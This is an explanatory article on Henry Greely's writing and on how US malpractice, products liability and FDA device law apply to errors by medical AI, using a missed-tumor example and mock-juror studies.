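# Henry Greely on liability and regulation of AI systems in medicine

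## Who Greely is and what he has published on AI

Henry T. "Hank" Greely is an American law professor who works on the legal and ethical problems of new biomedical technologies. He has taught at Stanford University since 1985 and focuses on genetics, assisted reproduction, neuroscience and stem cell research. He has written a good deal about how the law should handle new technologies such as genetic tests, but very little about artificial intelligence (AI). Doctors now use AI to help read scans and suggest diagnoses. When an AI error injures a patient, someone has to decide who pays, whether a regulator should have checked the software first, and whether the doctor should have used it at all.

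Greely trained in general law. After Yale Law School he clerked for Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, worked in the Departments of Defense and Energy, and litigated in Los Angeles for four years, according to his CV (Stanford Law School, 2025). He has held a courtesy professorship in genetics at Stanford since 1998 and has directed the law school's Center for Law and the Biosciences since 2004. In 2013 he co-founded the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*, which he still co-edited in April 2025. He wrote *The End of Sex and the Future of Human Reproduction* (2016), on how people may come to conceive children, and *CRISPR People* (2021), on editing human DNA.

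His course on the law of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and medical devices, is the one most relevant to medical AI. Stanford Law School also lists FDA law among his areas of expertise. He has experience with medical data through the research biobank of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, which he has advised since 2014, first on bioethics and later on science.

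### His published record

Greely's 26-page CV, last updated on April 5, 2025, lists no article on malpractice and AI. The only title in it that contains the words "artificial intelligence" is *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, CRISPR — and Dogs and Cats* (Greely, 2018), an essay that explores the idea that the more predictable and controllable a thing is, the more its creator should answer for the harm it does. The essay grew out of two conferences in early 2017, and the *UC Davis Law Review* published it in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

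In a footnote to the piece, Greely wrote that he knew "very little about artificial intelligence and robots or the law thereof", and that he had never taught criminal law or torts (the law of civil wrongs, which includes malpractice). He thanked Ryan Calo, a leading scholar of robot law, for an impromptu tutorial. This is the only piece in which Greely deals directly with accountability for AI, but it is exploratory by his own account and does not focus on medicine.

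A larger group of his papers, nearly all co-written, concerns health data. *Data Mining for Health* (2018), with Nicole Martinez-Martin, Tom Insel and others, examines the ethics of digital phenotyping, which means inferring a person's mental or physical health from data that phones and other devices collect. *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (2021), with Martinez-Martin and Mildred Cho, reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. *Clinical Genomics, Big Data, and Electronic Medical Records* (2017), with Jennifer Kulynych, discusses the conflict between patients' rights and research that uses their records. In 2017 and 2019 he also wrote with two large groups of co-authors about a "medical information commons", a shared pool of health data. These papers are relevant to AI because developers need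 such data to build medical software, and because digital phenotyping depends on software to turn the data into a judgment about a person.

Greely has also worked on regulating technologies such as lie detectors and genetic tests, which resemble medical AI in one important respect: companies sell them to buyers who cannot easily tell whether they work. In *Premarket Approval Regulation for Lie Detection* (2005), he raised the idea of requiring makers of lie detectors to win approval before selling them. *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection* (2007), with Judy Illes, argues for regulating lie detectors that rely on brain measurements. *23andMe, the Food and Drug Administration, and the Future of Genetic Testing* (2014), with Patricia Zettler and Jacob Sherkow, is about a company that sells genetic tests directly to the public. In February 2015, he was part of a Stanford group that sent the FDA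 comments on its draft plan for overseeing laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs and uses itself. *The Future of DTC Genomics and the Law* (2020) returns to direct-to-consumer genetic testing. *Governing Emerging Technologies* (2022) is more general and pairs looking ahead for new technologies with later audits of how they turned out. He has also discussed the FDA's regulation of genetic tests with Zettler and Sherkow on a Stanford Law School podcast.

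The item on Greely's CV closest to malpractice is a 1999 commentary in the *Western Journal of Medicine* on whether physicians have a duty to disclose their mistakes.

According to his CV, Greely had not published an article on AI and malpractice by April 2025. The CV is a poor guide to what he has said in talks, however. He gives about 15 to 20 presentations a year, to audiences that range from universities to local civic groups, and notes that he "long ago gave up trying to keep track of them". He may well have answered questions on the subject at some of them.

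His later publications do not change that. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025) opens by remarking that machine learning now extracts much more information from existing recordings of brain activity, then discusses how judges should treat brain evidence, including lie detection. It is a chapter of Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), a handbook for federal judges published on December 31, 2025. The manual's catalog entry omits Greely's name, but the table of contents that Bexis reproduced on the *Drug and Device Law* blog credits the chapter to him and Nita Farahany. James Baker and Laurie Hobart wrote the manual's separate guide to artificial intelligence. Greely also took part in *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project*, a conversation with the geneticists Marcus Feldman and Mary-Claire King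 about an effort to study human genetic variation.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, is the Stanford scholar who has written at length on liability for medical AI. Stanford Law School's *Center for Law and the Biosciences (CLB)* page lists her among the faculty of the center Greely directs. Her work is easy to credit to him, but he is not an author of any of the sources described here. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) asked who will be responsible when AI contributes to a patient's injury. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, summarizes that article. Mello was also the guest for KFF's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026), which covered who answers for errors.

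### How a negligence claim works

In the United States, state law governs most suits over medical injuries, and its details vary by state. The usual claim is medical malpractice, which means that a health professional negligently injured a patient by giving care below the professional standard. A patient who sues has to show that each of four things is more likely than not.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to mark suspicious spots on chest scans. The program does not mark a small tumor, the radiologist misses it too, and another doctor finds the cancer a year later.

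The patient must first show that the radiologist owed them a duty. This is normally easy, since a doctor who takes on a patient's care owes that patient reasonable skill, and a radiologist generally owes it even to patients they never meet. The patient must then show that the radiologist's reading breached this duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. Overlooking a tumor is not in itself a breach, because competent radiologists overlook some.

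Causation is often harder to prove. The patient has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. If the cancer was already incurable on the day of the scan, the claim fails under the traditional rule even if the reading was careless, though some states let patients recover for the loss of a chance of a better outcome. Finally, the patient must have suffered damage, such as a worse illness, lost earnings or pain. If a second doctor corrects a careless reading before it does any harm, the patient has no claim.

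The two sides at trial argue mostly about the standard of care, and the evidence comes mainly from expert witnesses. The patient's side calls a doctor, usually from the defendant's specialty, to testify about what competent practitioners do and where the defendant fell short. The defense calls its own expert, and the jury decides which to believe. Courts don't require experts only when the mistake is obvious to anyone, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Clinical guidelines, a manufacturer's instructions and the hospital's own policies can also be evidence, but they rarely settle the matter alone.

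Traditionally, a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice had a strong defense, but that defense has occasionally failed. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the experts on both sides agreed that the specialty did not routinely test people her age. Few courts have followed that decision, but it shows that professional custom can lag behind a cheap and useful technology, and that a court may refuse to accept custom as an excuse.

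In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that following the standard of care protects physicians, which gives cautious doctors a reason to stay with familiar practice. But the standard changes as practice changes, and Stanford HAI's brief raises the possibility that declining to adopt a new tool could come to look harmful.

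How courts will apply all this to AI is uncertain, partly because they have had few chances to do so. Griffin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care*, reported that electronic health records with AI features already played a growing role in malpractice cases, while Stanford HAI described the case law on AI as sparse. Both can be true because a record system can matter to a lawsuit without a judge having to rule on who is liable for the AI. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) pointed to the legal problem that arises when neither the doctor nor the manufacturer can explain why a program made its recommendation. Schweikart, in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, adds that the data behind a program, and how its developers used them, also make liability hard to assess.

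### Manufacturers, hospitals and the FDA

The patient in the example might also sue the company that made the program under products liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that defective products cause. The court would examine the product instead of a professional's conduct, which is the focus in malpractice, and the patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

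A product can be defective in several ways. A single unit may have been made incorrectly, in which case the maker is liable however careful it was. This is strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault. The older example in Greely's essay is the keeper of a dangerous wild animal, who must pay for the damage it does when it escapes. A whole product line may also be badly designed, and many courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Or the maker may have failed to warn of a risk. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the maker generally meets its duty to warn by telling the doctor, whom the law expects to pass on the important information to the patient.

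Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and strict products liability usually does not apply to either. A patient can still sue a developer for ordinary negligence, but must prove that the developer was careless.

The hospital can be liable in two ways. Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs its employees commit at work, so a hospital is liable for a careless nurse or salaried radiologist even if its managers did everything right. But many American doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital is not ordinarily liable for their wrongs. Courts in many states make an exception where the hospital led patients to believe that the doctor worked for it, which happens most often in emergency rooms.

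A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young football player lost part of his leg after a doctor set it in a badly fitted cast, and the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital for its own failures of supervision. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital must maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, choose competent physicians, oversee those who practice there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. Several of these duties could apply to the scan-reading program. A patient might argue that the hospital bought it without testing it on local patients, or didn't train the radiologists in when to distrust it. The patient could make either argument without proving that the radiologist did anything wrong.

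Lawsuits of this kind come after an injury, but the FDA can act before a product reaches anyone. The FDA regulates medical devices, including software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and it requires premarket review of the safety and effectiveness of many of the riskier ones. It does not regulate the practice of medicine, so doctors may generally use a lawfully sold device as they judge best. Congress has also excluded some software from the FDA's device authority, including certain programs that give clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review for themselves.

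## Who should answer when medical AI errs

### Greely's argument from pets to machines

In much of the United States, a dog's owner has to pay for damage the dog does while trespassing, but a cat's owner usually does not. Greely had told his property law students this for decades as the setup to a joke. In his 2018 essay, he looked into the difference and suggested two main reasons for it. Cats are harder to control than dogs, since nobody can realistically leash or muzzle them, and people do not expect them to do much harm.

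He used the comparison to try out a broader idea about people, machines and engineered organisms. If a thing's behavior is completely predictable or controllable, its creator or controller should answer for it. If not, the thing should answer for itself, though its creator may still share the blame, especially if the thing is dangerous. He meant this mainly as a prediction of how American legal culture would react, not as a policy proposal. The analogy is incomplete because nobody makes the cat pay when a court excuses its owner. The neighbor bears the loss, as a keeper of prize pigeons did in *Buckle v. Holmes*, a 1926 English case that Greely cites.

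Greely next applied the idea to adults. He would excuse a person whose behavior someone else completely controlled, and he imagined researchers steering a human arm with brain electrodes, as neuroscientists have done with monkeys. But he could find few real examples and called the practical implications for humans minimal today. The idea fits children better. Babies are predictable, under their parents' control and almost harmless, and the law holds children more accountable for what they do as they grow less predictable. Under Anglo-American common law, parents are not automatically liable for harm their children cause, but they may be if they supervised them carelessly.

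Greely then discussed robots, which he defined broadly enough to include a microwave oven. He thought a microwave's maker and user should answer for it because they control what it does. An AI that behaves in ways people cannot predict seemed to him more like an independent contractor than an employee, and people who hire contractors are not generally liable for physical harm the contractors cause. He asked himself whether he was proposing to hold AI personally accountable and answered, "I think so." He noted that the law already treats corporations as artificial persons and that courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay claims against it. The law could require an AI to have enough assets or insurance to cover its likely debts before anyone could use it, much as states require insurance for cars.

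AI makers could still be liable. Greely compared them to a hospital, which can be liable for its own carelessness in letting an independent doctor practice there. He thought a similar negligence rule might suit AI makers better than strict product liability, though strict liability could apply to sensitive or dangerous uses.

His last case was genetically modified organisms, which reproduce and spread in ways nobody can fully predict. He wanted regulators to assess their risks and benefits before release, and also suggested insurance and "kill switches". Some releases might call for strict liability, while releasing a blight-resistant chestnut tree might need only a negligence rule.

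In the essay, Greely wrote almost nothing about AI in medicine. He listed four works on liability for health care AI in one footnote and used the hospital only as an analogy. He did not say whether diagnosis would count as a dangerous use. He acknowledged that other scholars had already published most, and quite possibly all, of his conclusions about AI, some of them more than 35 years earlier.

No talk or interview has surfaced in which Greely says who should pay when medical AI injures a patient. When Pashin (2022), in *Exploring Law and the Biosciences*, asked him about the role of lawyers in the field, he said they work out how regulations interact, "what the tort implications are, and what the insurance questions might be". Neither malpractice nor AI came up. A November 2024 podcast episode from Stanford Law School, *Exploring AI in Healthcare*, discusses the legal problems of medical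 AI, but the guests were Mello and Guha.

### One missed tumor under six approaches

The chest scan described earlier, on which a program and a radiologist both miss a small tumor, can illustrate how the main proposals differ. In this example, which is not Greely's, the cancer was curable on the day of the scan but has spread by the time another doctor finds it.

Applying Greely's essay to this case takes some guesswork. He was thinking of AI that controls a machine, whereas this program only advises a doctor. But nobody can say in advance which tumors it will miss, so it probably counts as unpredictable in his sense. The patient could then claim against the program's own insurance. The developer would pay if it had built or tested the program carelessly, and the hospital if it had chosen the program carelessly. The radiologist would still face an ordinary malpractice claim.

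Greely did not say whether a patient with a claim against the program would have to prove that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumor, or only that the program missed it. The second would be far easier to prove. The developer or the hospital would have to buy the insurance, so the program would not really be paying.

His proposal is also far from current law. Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics in 2026 that the law has no framework for suing a machine. The insurance part looks more practical. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reported that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. That did not require treating its software as a legal person.

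Mello and Guha expect existing law to adapt, as it has to earlier technologies. According to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), they reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 had nothing to do with health care, so the sample is better evidence of how judges treat software in general than of how they treat medical AI. Most claims involved software used to manage care or resources, consulted by doctors when making decisions, or built into medical devices.

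The missed tumor case involves software that doctors consult. Guha and Mello explained in Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024) that patients in such cases bring a malpractice claim alleging that the doctor should have caught the error or reached the right answer independently. Patients also bring a products liability claim against the developer. The patient here would have to show that the radiologist acted unreasonably in accepting the program's result, which would be easier if the radiologist knew that the program often missed small tumors. The hospital could be liable for failing to test or monitor the program. The developer would be the hardest to hold liable, because most states require proof of a safer alternative design, and patients can rarely see enough of an AI system to propose one.

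Mello and Guha advise dividing the risk by contract. Mello told Stanford HAI that hospitals have a strong position in negotiations because vendors are eager to sell, often in exchange for patient data. A hospital could insist that the developer bear its share of any liability, and refuse disclaimers that shift liability to users. This is sensible for a large hospital with good lawyers, but smaller ones may have less leverage. Such a contract also does not help patients prove their case, because it only settles which defendant pays.

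Price, Gerke and Cohen were more worried about what the law encourages doctors to do. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, they compared eight cases, which varied by whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Doctors were generally safe from liability if they gave standard care, even when the AI had correctly recommended something else. They risked liability if they gave nonstandard care that injured the patient. As MedTech Dive reported, this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, so patients lose the benefit when the AI's recommendation is better than the doctor's plan.

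In the missed tumor case, the program wrongly confirmed the radiologist's reading. Its agreement would not protect the radiologist if a competent colleague would have seen the tumor. The article is mainly about physicians and covers the hospital and the developer in less detail. Its authors also expected the standard of care to change as AI spread. A radiologist might then be negligent for not using such a program, although using one would not excuse a careless reading.

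Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, suggest a way to overcome the courts' reluctance to treat software as a product. The FDA has authority over medical products but not medical services, so if it regulates a program, it has already decided that the program is a product. They think state courts would probably defer to that decision. The argument applies well to the scan reader, because Congress left software that analyzes medical images under the FDA's control.

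The patient could then sue the developer in strict liability, unless federal law barred the claim, and still sue the radiologist for malpractice. Evans and Pasquale think such suits might improve safety, because developers often train software on unrepresentative data and refuse to let outsiders examine it. But the patient would have to prove a defect, and even a well-designed program misses some tumors. The developer could also argue that its program made no difference, since the radiologist looked at the same image and saw nothing. The patient would need evidence that a better program would have marked the tumor and that the radiologist would then have acted on it.

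In *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2021), Benny Chan proposed treating the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for the injuries its AI causes. The patient would not have to work out which of them was at fault, and all three would have a strong reason to prevent errors. This is the most attractive proposal for the patient in the example, who knows the least about what went wrong. But a radiologist who read the scan as well as any colleague would still have to share the cost. A hospital might also avoid a program that reduced the total number of misses if misses made without AI led to liability only when someone was negligent.

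Doctors want to move liability in the other direction. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws protecting physicians who use AI products as intended. Manufacturers and vendors would be liable instead, and possibly health systems that require doctors to use a product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA objects to indemnification clauses, which can make a vendor's customers cover the vendor's losses.

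The AMA represents the people its proposal would protect, but it has a reasonable case where a hospital forces doctors to use a tool they did not choose. The case of the missed tumor is less clear. If the maker intended its program only to aid a radiologist who also reads the whole scan, a radiologist who merely glanced at the scan did not use the program as intended.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

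Few malpractice cases reach a jury, but lawyers settle the others partly by guessing what a jury would do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested those guesses in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. They analyzed answers from 1,356 of them, having excluded the rest mostly for failing comprehension checks.

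Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard dose or one five times higher, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and analyzed the answers of 1,202 US adults. The average ratings from the two US samples were:

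| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Tobia and colleagues, 2020 | Tacconelli and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave a nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

These results are hard to reconcile with Price, Gerke and Cohen's view that standard care protects doctors whatever the AI's advice. If it did, participants should have judged the doctor who rejected nonstandard advice about as favorably as the one who followed standard advice. In both samples, they judged the doctor who rejected the advice less favorably. In 2020, they even rated rejecting nonstandard advice as slightly less reasonable than following it, and in 2023 the two ratings did not differ significantly.

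Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. Neither group rated rejecting nonstandard advice as significantly more reasonable than following it. The experiments do not overturn the legal analysis, because the participants, unlike real jurors, heard no expert witnesses.

Another experiment tested a case closer to the missed tumor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 72.9% of jurors sided with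 the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case when an AI had flagged the problem. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and also when they learned the AI's error rate.

Code & Cure, a podcast that discussed the study, noted that a radiologist gains little protection when the AI misses the finding too, so the program's failure to spot the tumor seems to help the radiologist in the example very little. This does not contradict Tobia and colleagues, who found that doctors looked better when they followed an AI's standard advice than when they rejected it. Every doctor in their experiment had consulted an AI, so it could not compare them with doctors who worked alone. When an AI disagrees with the radiologist, its output may be strong evidence for the patient.

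### What courts have decided

Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that few precedents yet existed on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. One case Stanford HAI discusses is *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reported that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This supports Mello and Guha's view that contracts matter, but here the contract protected the developer. A hospital that signs such an agreement without negotiating may leave its doctors to answer for the software's mistakes.

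Rulings outside medicine may help patients more. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward, treating the app as a product where they concerned its design. The early ruling did not decide whether the company was at fault, but it suggests that the old objection to treating software as a product is weakening. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

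Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that in most states health care providers are still responsible when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He described a standoff between health systems and leading AI developers over who will be responsible for more independent AI agents, and said Utah was considering shared liability.

### Whether doctors can check the AI

Much of the disagreement is about how well a doctor can check the AI's work. Ordinary malpractice law works reasonably well when a radiologist could easily have caught the program's mistake. Otherwise, blaming the radiologist punishes someone who could not have prevented the injury.

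Radiologists are better able than many doctors to check a program's results, because they can see the same image. But when the program reports nothing, they have no particular spot to examine. The only thorough check is to read the whole scan as though the program did not exist, and that takes up much of the time the program was supposed to save. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, but Bettelheim questioned whether doctors will have the time.

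Other kinds of AI are harder to check. In the AMA's example, an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to verify the information it used. Bettelheim reported that an AI that sorts patients by urgency can also misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing. Nicolas Terry, a health law scholar, told the Petrie-Flom Center's *Malfunction, Malpractice?* podcast that as machines make more of the decisions, he expects responsibility to move from clinicians toward developers and the institutions that install the machines.

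According to Tanner, the AMA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. That is a good principle, but it does not pick out one party in the missed tumor case. The developer chose the training data and can improve the program. The hospital can compare the program's results with what doctors later find in the same patients. A radiologist could use the program for years without noticing that it tends to miss one kind of tumor, because those patients may later see another doctor. But only the radiologist could have caught this mistake on the day of the scan.

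## How far the FDA should control medical AI

### Greely's case for testing lie detectors first

Greely's ideas about regulating products like medical AI go back to at least 2005, when he proposed premarket approval for lie detectors. At the time, companies were developing lie detectors based on brain activity.

Greely's 2005 commentary responded to *Emerging Neurotechnologies for Lie-Detection* (2005), in which Wolpe, Foster and Langleben showed how a fairly accurate test can do great harm when few of the people taking it are lying. They imagined screening government employees, of whom one in 1,000 was lying. The best polygraph results they cited came from mock crimes, where the test caught about 85% of liars and cleared about 85% of truthful people. Among 10,000 employees, that test would catch eight or nine of the ten liars and wrongly flag about 1,500 truthful employees. If it were used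 on criminal suspects, half of whom were lying, about 85% of those it flagged would be liars.

Greely made his own argument in a 2009 chapter, *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, a short version of the case he and Judy Illes had made in 2007. Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were already selling tests based on functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. No Lie MRI's market projections assumed a price of $1,800 a test (Greely and Illes, 2007).

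Twelve peer-reviewed studies had linked lying to patterns of brain activity, but Greely found them unconvincing. Researchers had repeated almost none of the experiments, and the studies often disagreed about which brain regions mattered. Only three tried to tell whether a particular person was lying, and two of those relied on four people. Most subjects were young, healthy and right-handed. Researchers told them to lie about things such as a playing card, with at most $50 at stake. A subject could also ruin a scan by moving their tongue.

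Greely feared for people whom a bad test wrongly labeled as liars, and for anyone harmed because a criminal had passed one. A lie detector that worked might bring benefits as well as dangers, but "ineffective lie detection has only harms, mitigated by no benefits". He therefore wanted to forbid all use outside research until a company had proved its method safe and effective, as drug makers must. He would have banned the polygraph too, but thought it too well established. In a December 2010 article for Scientific American, he specified that the testing should be independent. The chapter left open which agency should judge the evidence and how accurate a lie detector would have to be.

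Greely did not apply this argument to medical AI, but much of it applies there too. Developers can also test a program on too few patients, or on patients unlike those who will later depend on it. The point about false accusations also holds, because a program that screens healthy people for a rare cancer can raise far more false alarms than true ones, even if it performs well on patients whose doctors already suspect cancer.

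### The dispute over 23andMe

In November 2013 the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports, which covered 254 diseases and conditions. Customers mailed in saliva, and the company looked for DNA variants linked to diseases or drug reactions. The FDA worried that people would act on inaccurate results, for example about their risk of breast cancer.

Greely supported the agency in *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013), a Stanford Law School blog post. Some of his colleagues doubted that the FDA had authority over these tests. He answered that federal law defines a device partly by its intended use, so even a plastic tube can be a device if a company sells it for diagnosing or preventing disease. 23andMe had advertised its service as a "first step in prevention". Greely expected the company to lose if it fought the FDA on this point.

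He also explained that a genetic test has to pass two checks. Analytic validation shows that the test correctly detects the DNA variants it is meant to detect, and clinical validation shows that those variants mean what the company tells customers they mean. Greely expected clinical validation to be much harder, and government investigators had found that companies interpreted the same variants very differently. He wanted 23andMe to pass both checks, because "tests of unknown accuracy are no better than no tests at all".

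At a Stanford panel on the dispute, covered by Vice, Greely said some people had been calling for rules on consumer genetics for about a decade. Zettler, Sherkow and Greely (2014) predicted that the FDA's action would help change which genetic tests patients could get and how they got them.

Nita Farahany, a Duke law professor who has often written with Greely, took the other side. In Duke Today's *FDA Overreached in Ordering 23andMe to Stop Selling DNA Tests* (2013), she said the company had empowered people to learn about their own genes and that the FDA was making this harder and more expensive.

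Greely discussed her concern at greater length in *The Future of DTC Genomics and the Law* (2020). He had no doubt that genetic information from a trained professional was usually better than information from a website, but noted that going to a professional could cost two to five times as much. Some people feared that customers would misread their results and harm themselves, while others asked why they should need a doctor's permission to learn about their own bodies. Greely called this a deep question about paternalism and liberty but did not try to settle it. He expected the dispute over medical uses to fade within a few years.

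This is consistent with his 2013 post, because a person can believe that a company must prove its test works and still be unsure whether customers should have to go through a doctor. For medical AI, his writing supports requiring proof more clearly than it supports requiring a doctor. Under his approach, the developer would have to prove both that a program measures a spot on a scan accurately and that it correctly identifies whether the spot is cancer, since a program might do the first perfectly and still get the second wrong.

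Greely's Stanford Law School CV lists no publication on how the FDA should oversee AI. He came closest to the subject in a reply to a reader of his 2013 post, in which he predicted that software would eventually interpret whole genomes. He thought the cost would depend on how often a person still had to make a judgment, but he did not say how the FDA should regulate the software.

### Laboratory tests and the limits of FDA power

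The FDA had long said it could regulate laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to. In 2014 it proposed to start regulating them, and in February 2015 Greely submitted comments for a group of Stanford faculty involved in genomics research. The same day, a Stanford law clinic filed separate comments for three researchers who study how genes affect drug responses. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Students Ask FDA to Protect Innovation and Patient Benefits* says the clinic's comments urged the agency to avoid rules that could stifle innovation. Greely's group may have disagreed with them.

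His 2013 post better reflects his own view. In it, he expected any long-term FDA plan for these tests to focus on analytic and clinical validation. He feared the same harm as with 23andMe, since a bad test can mislead a patient no matter who runs it.

The laboratories' trade association hired two prominent lawyers to argue that the plan was illegal. Tribe and Clement (2015) wrote that a laboratory provides a service to doctors and does not manufacture a product. Congress had already passed a separate law for laboratories and put a different agency in charge of it. Tribe and Clement also objected that the FDA was imposing new duties through guidance, without the formal process that binding rules require. The FDA (2017) received more than 300 sets of comments and dropped the plan to give Congress time to act.

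Congress did not pass a law, and in 2024 the FDA issued a formal rule. The trade association sued. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA* (2025), a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests are professional services and not devices. This had been Tribe and Clement's main argument ten years earlier. The FDA did not appeal.

The ruling could matter for AI because a hospital laboratory that builds its own program to read tissue samples might argue that it too is only providing a service. A company that sells software to hospitals has a weaker argument. In 2016 Congress removed certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if software could never be a device.

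### When software counts as a medical device

Whether software counts as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it to do, as with 23andMe's plastic tube. A program with a medical purpose can be a device even if it runs on an ordinary computer, and regulators call it software as a medical device when it is not part of medical hardware. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including hospital administration programs, electronic patient records, and fitness apps unrelated to disease.

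The Cures Act also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about particular patients. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
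- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The scan reader fails the first condition. A program that suggests an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the doctor the laboratory results and the guideline it used. If it gives only the drug's name, the doctor has nothing to review. Many AI models fall between these cases because they can list the information they used without showing how they weighed it.

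In guidance from September 2022, the FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly. Software that gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a disease, or that was meant for urgent decisions, would usually still count as a device. One reason was automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The agency also recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which patients it is for, and how well it performed in testing.

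The FDA loosened this approach in January 2026, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent changes as somewhat deregulatory. Guidance is not binding, and the FDA can revise it again without congressional approval.

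### The three routes to market

If software is a device, the FDA's demands depend mostly on its risk. Some low-risk devices need no premarket review. The others generally take one of three routes, which also affect whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer:

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show | State injury suits against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to an existing device | It is substantially equivalent to a device legally on the market | Most can go ahead |
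| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no close equivalent | General or special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective | Less settled |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that it is safe and effective | Federal law bars many of them |

The Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Most were for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most took the 510(k) route. The FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026, however, it gave "breakthrough" status to a generative AI application that the company RecovryAI makes for patients. That status speeds up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

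The regulation Greely proposed for lie detectors is much closer to premarket approval than to the 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a developer compares its program with an older one, and the FDA can accept the comparison without new clinical trials. If the older program was never shown to help patients, the new one may not have been either.

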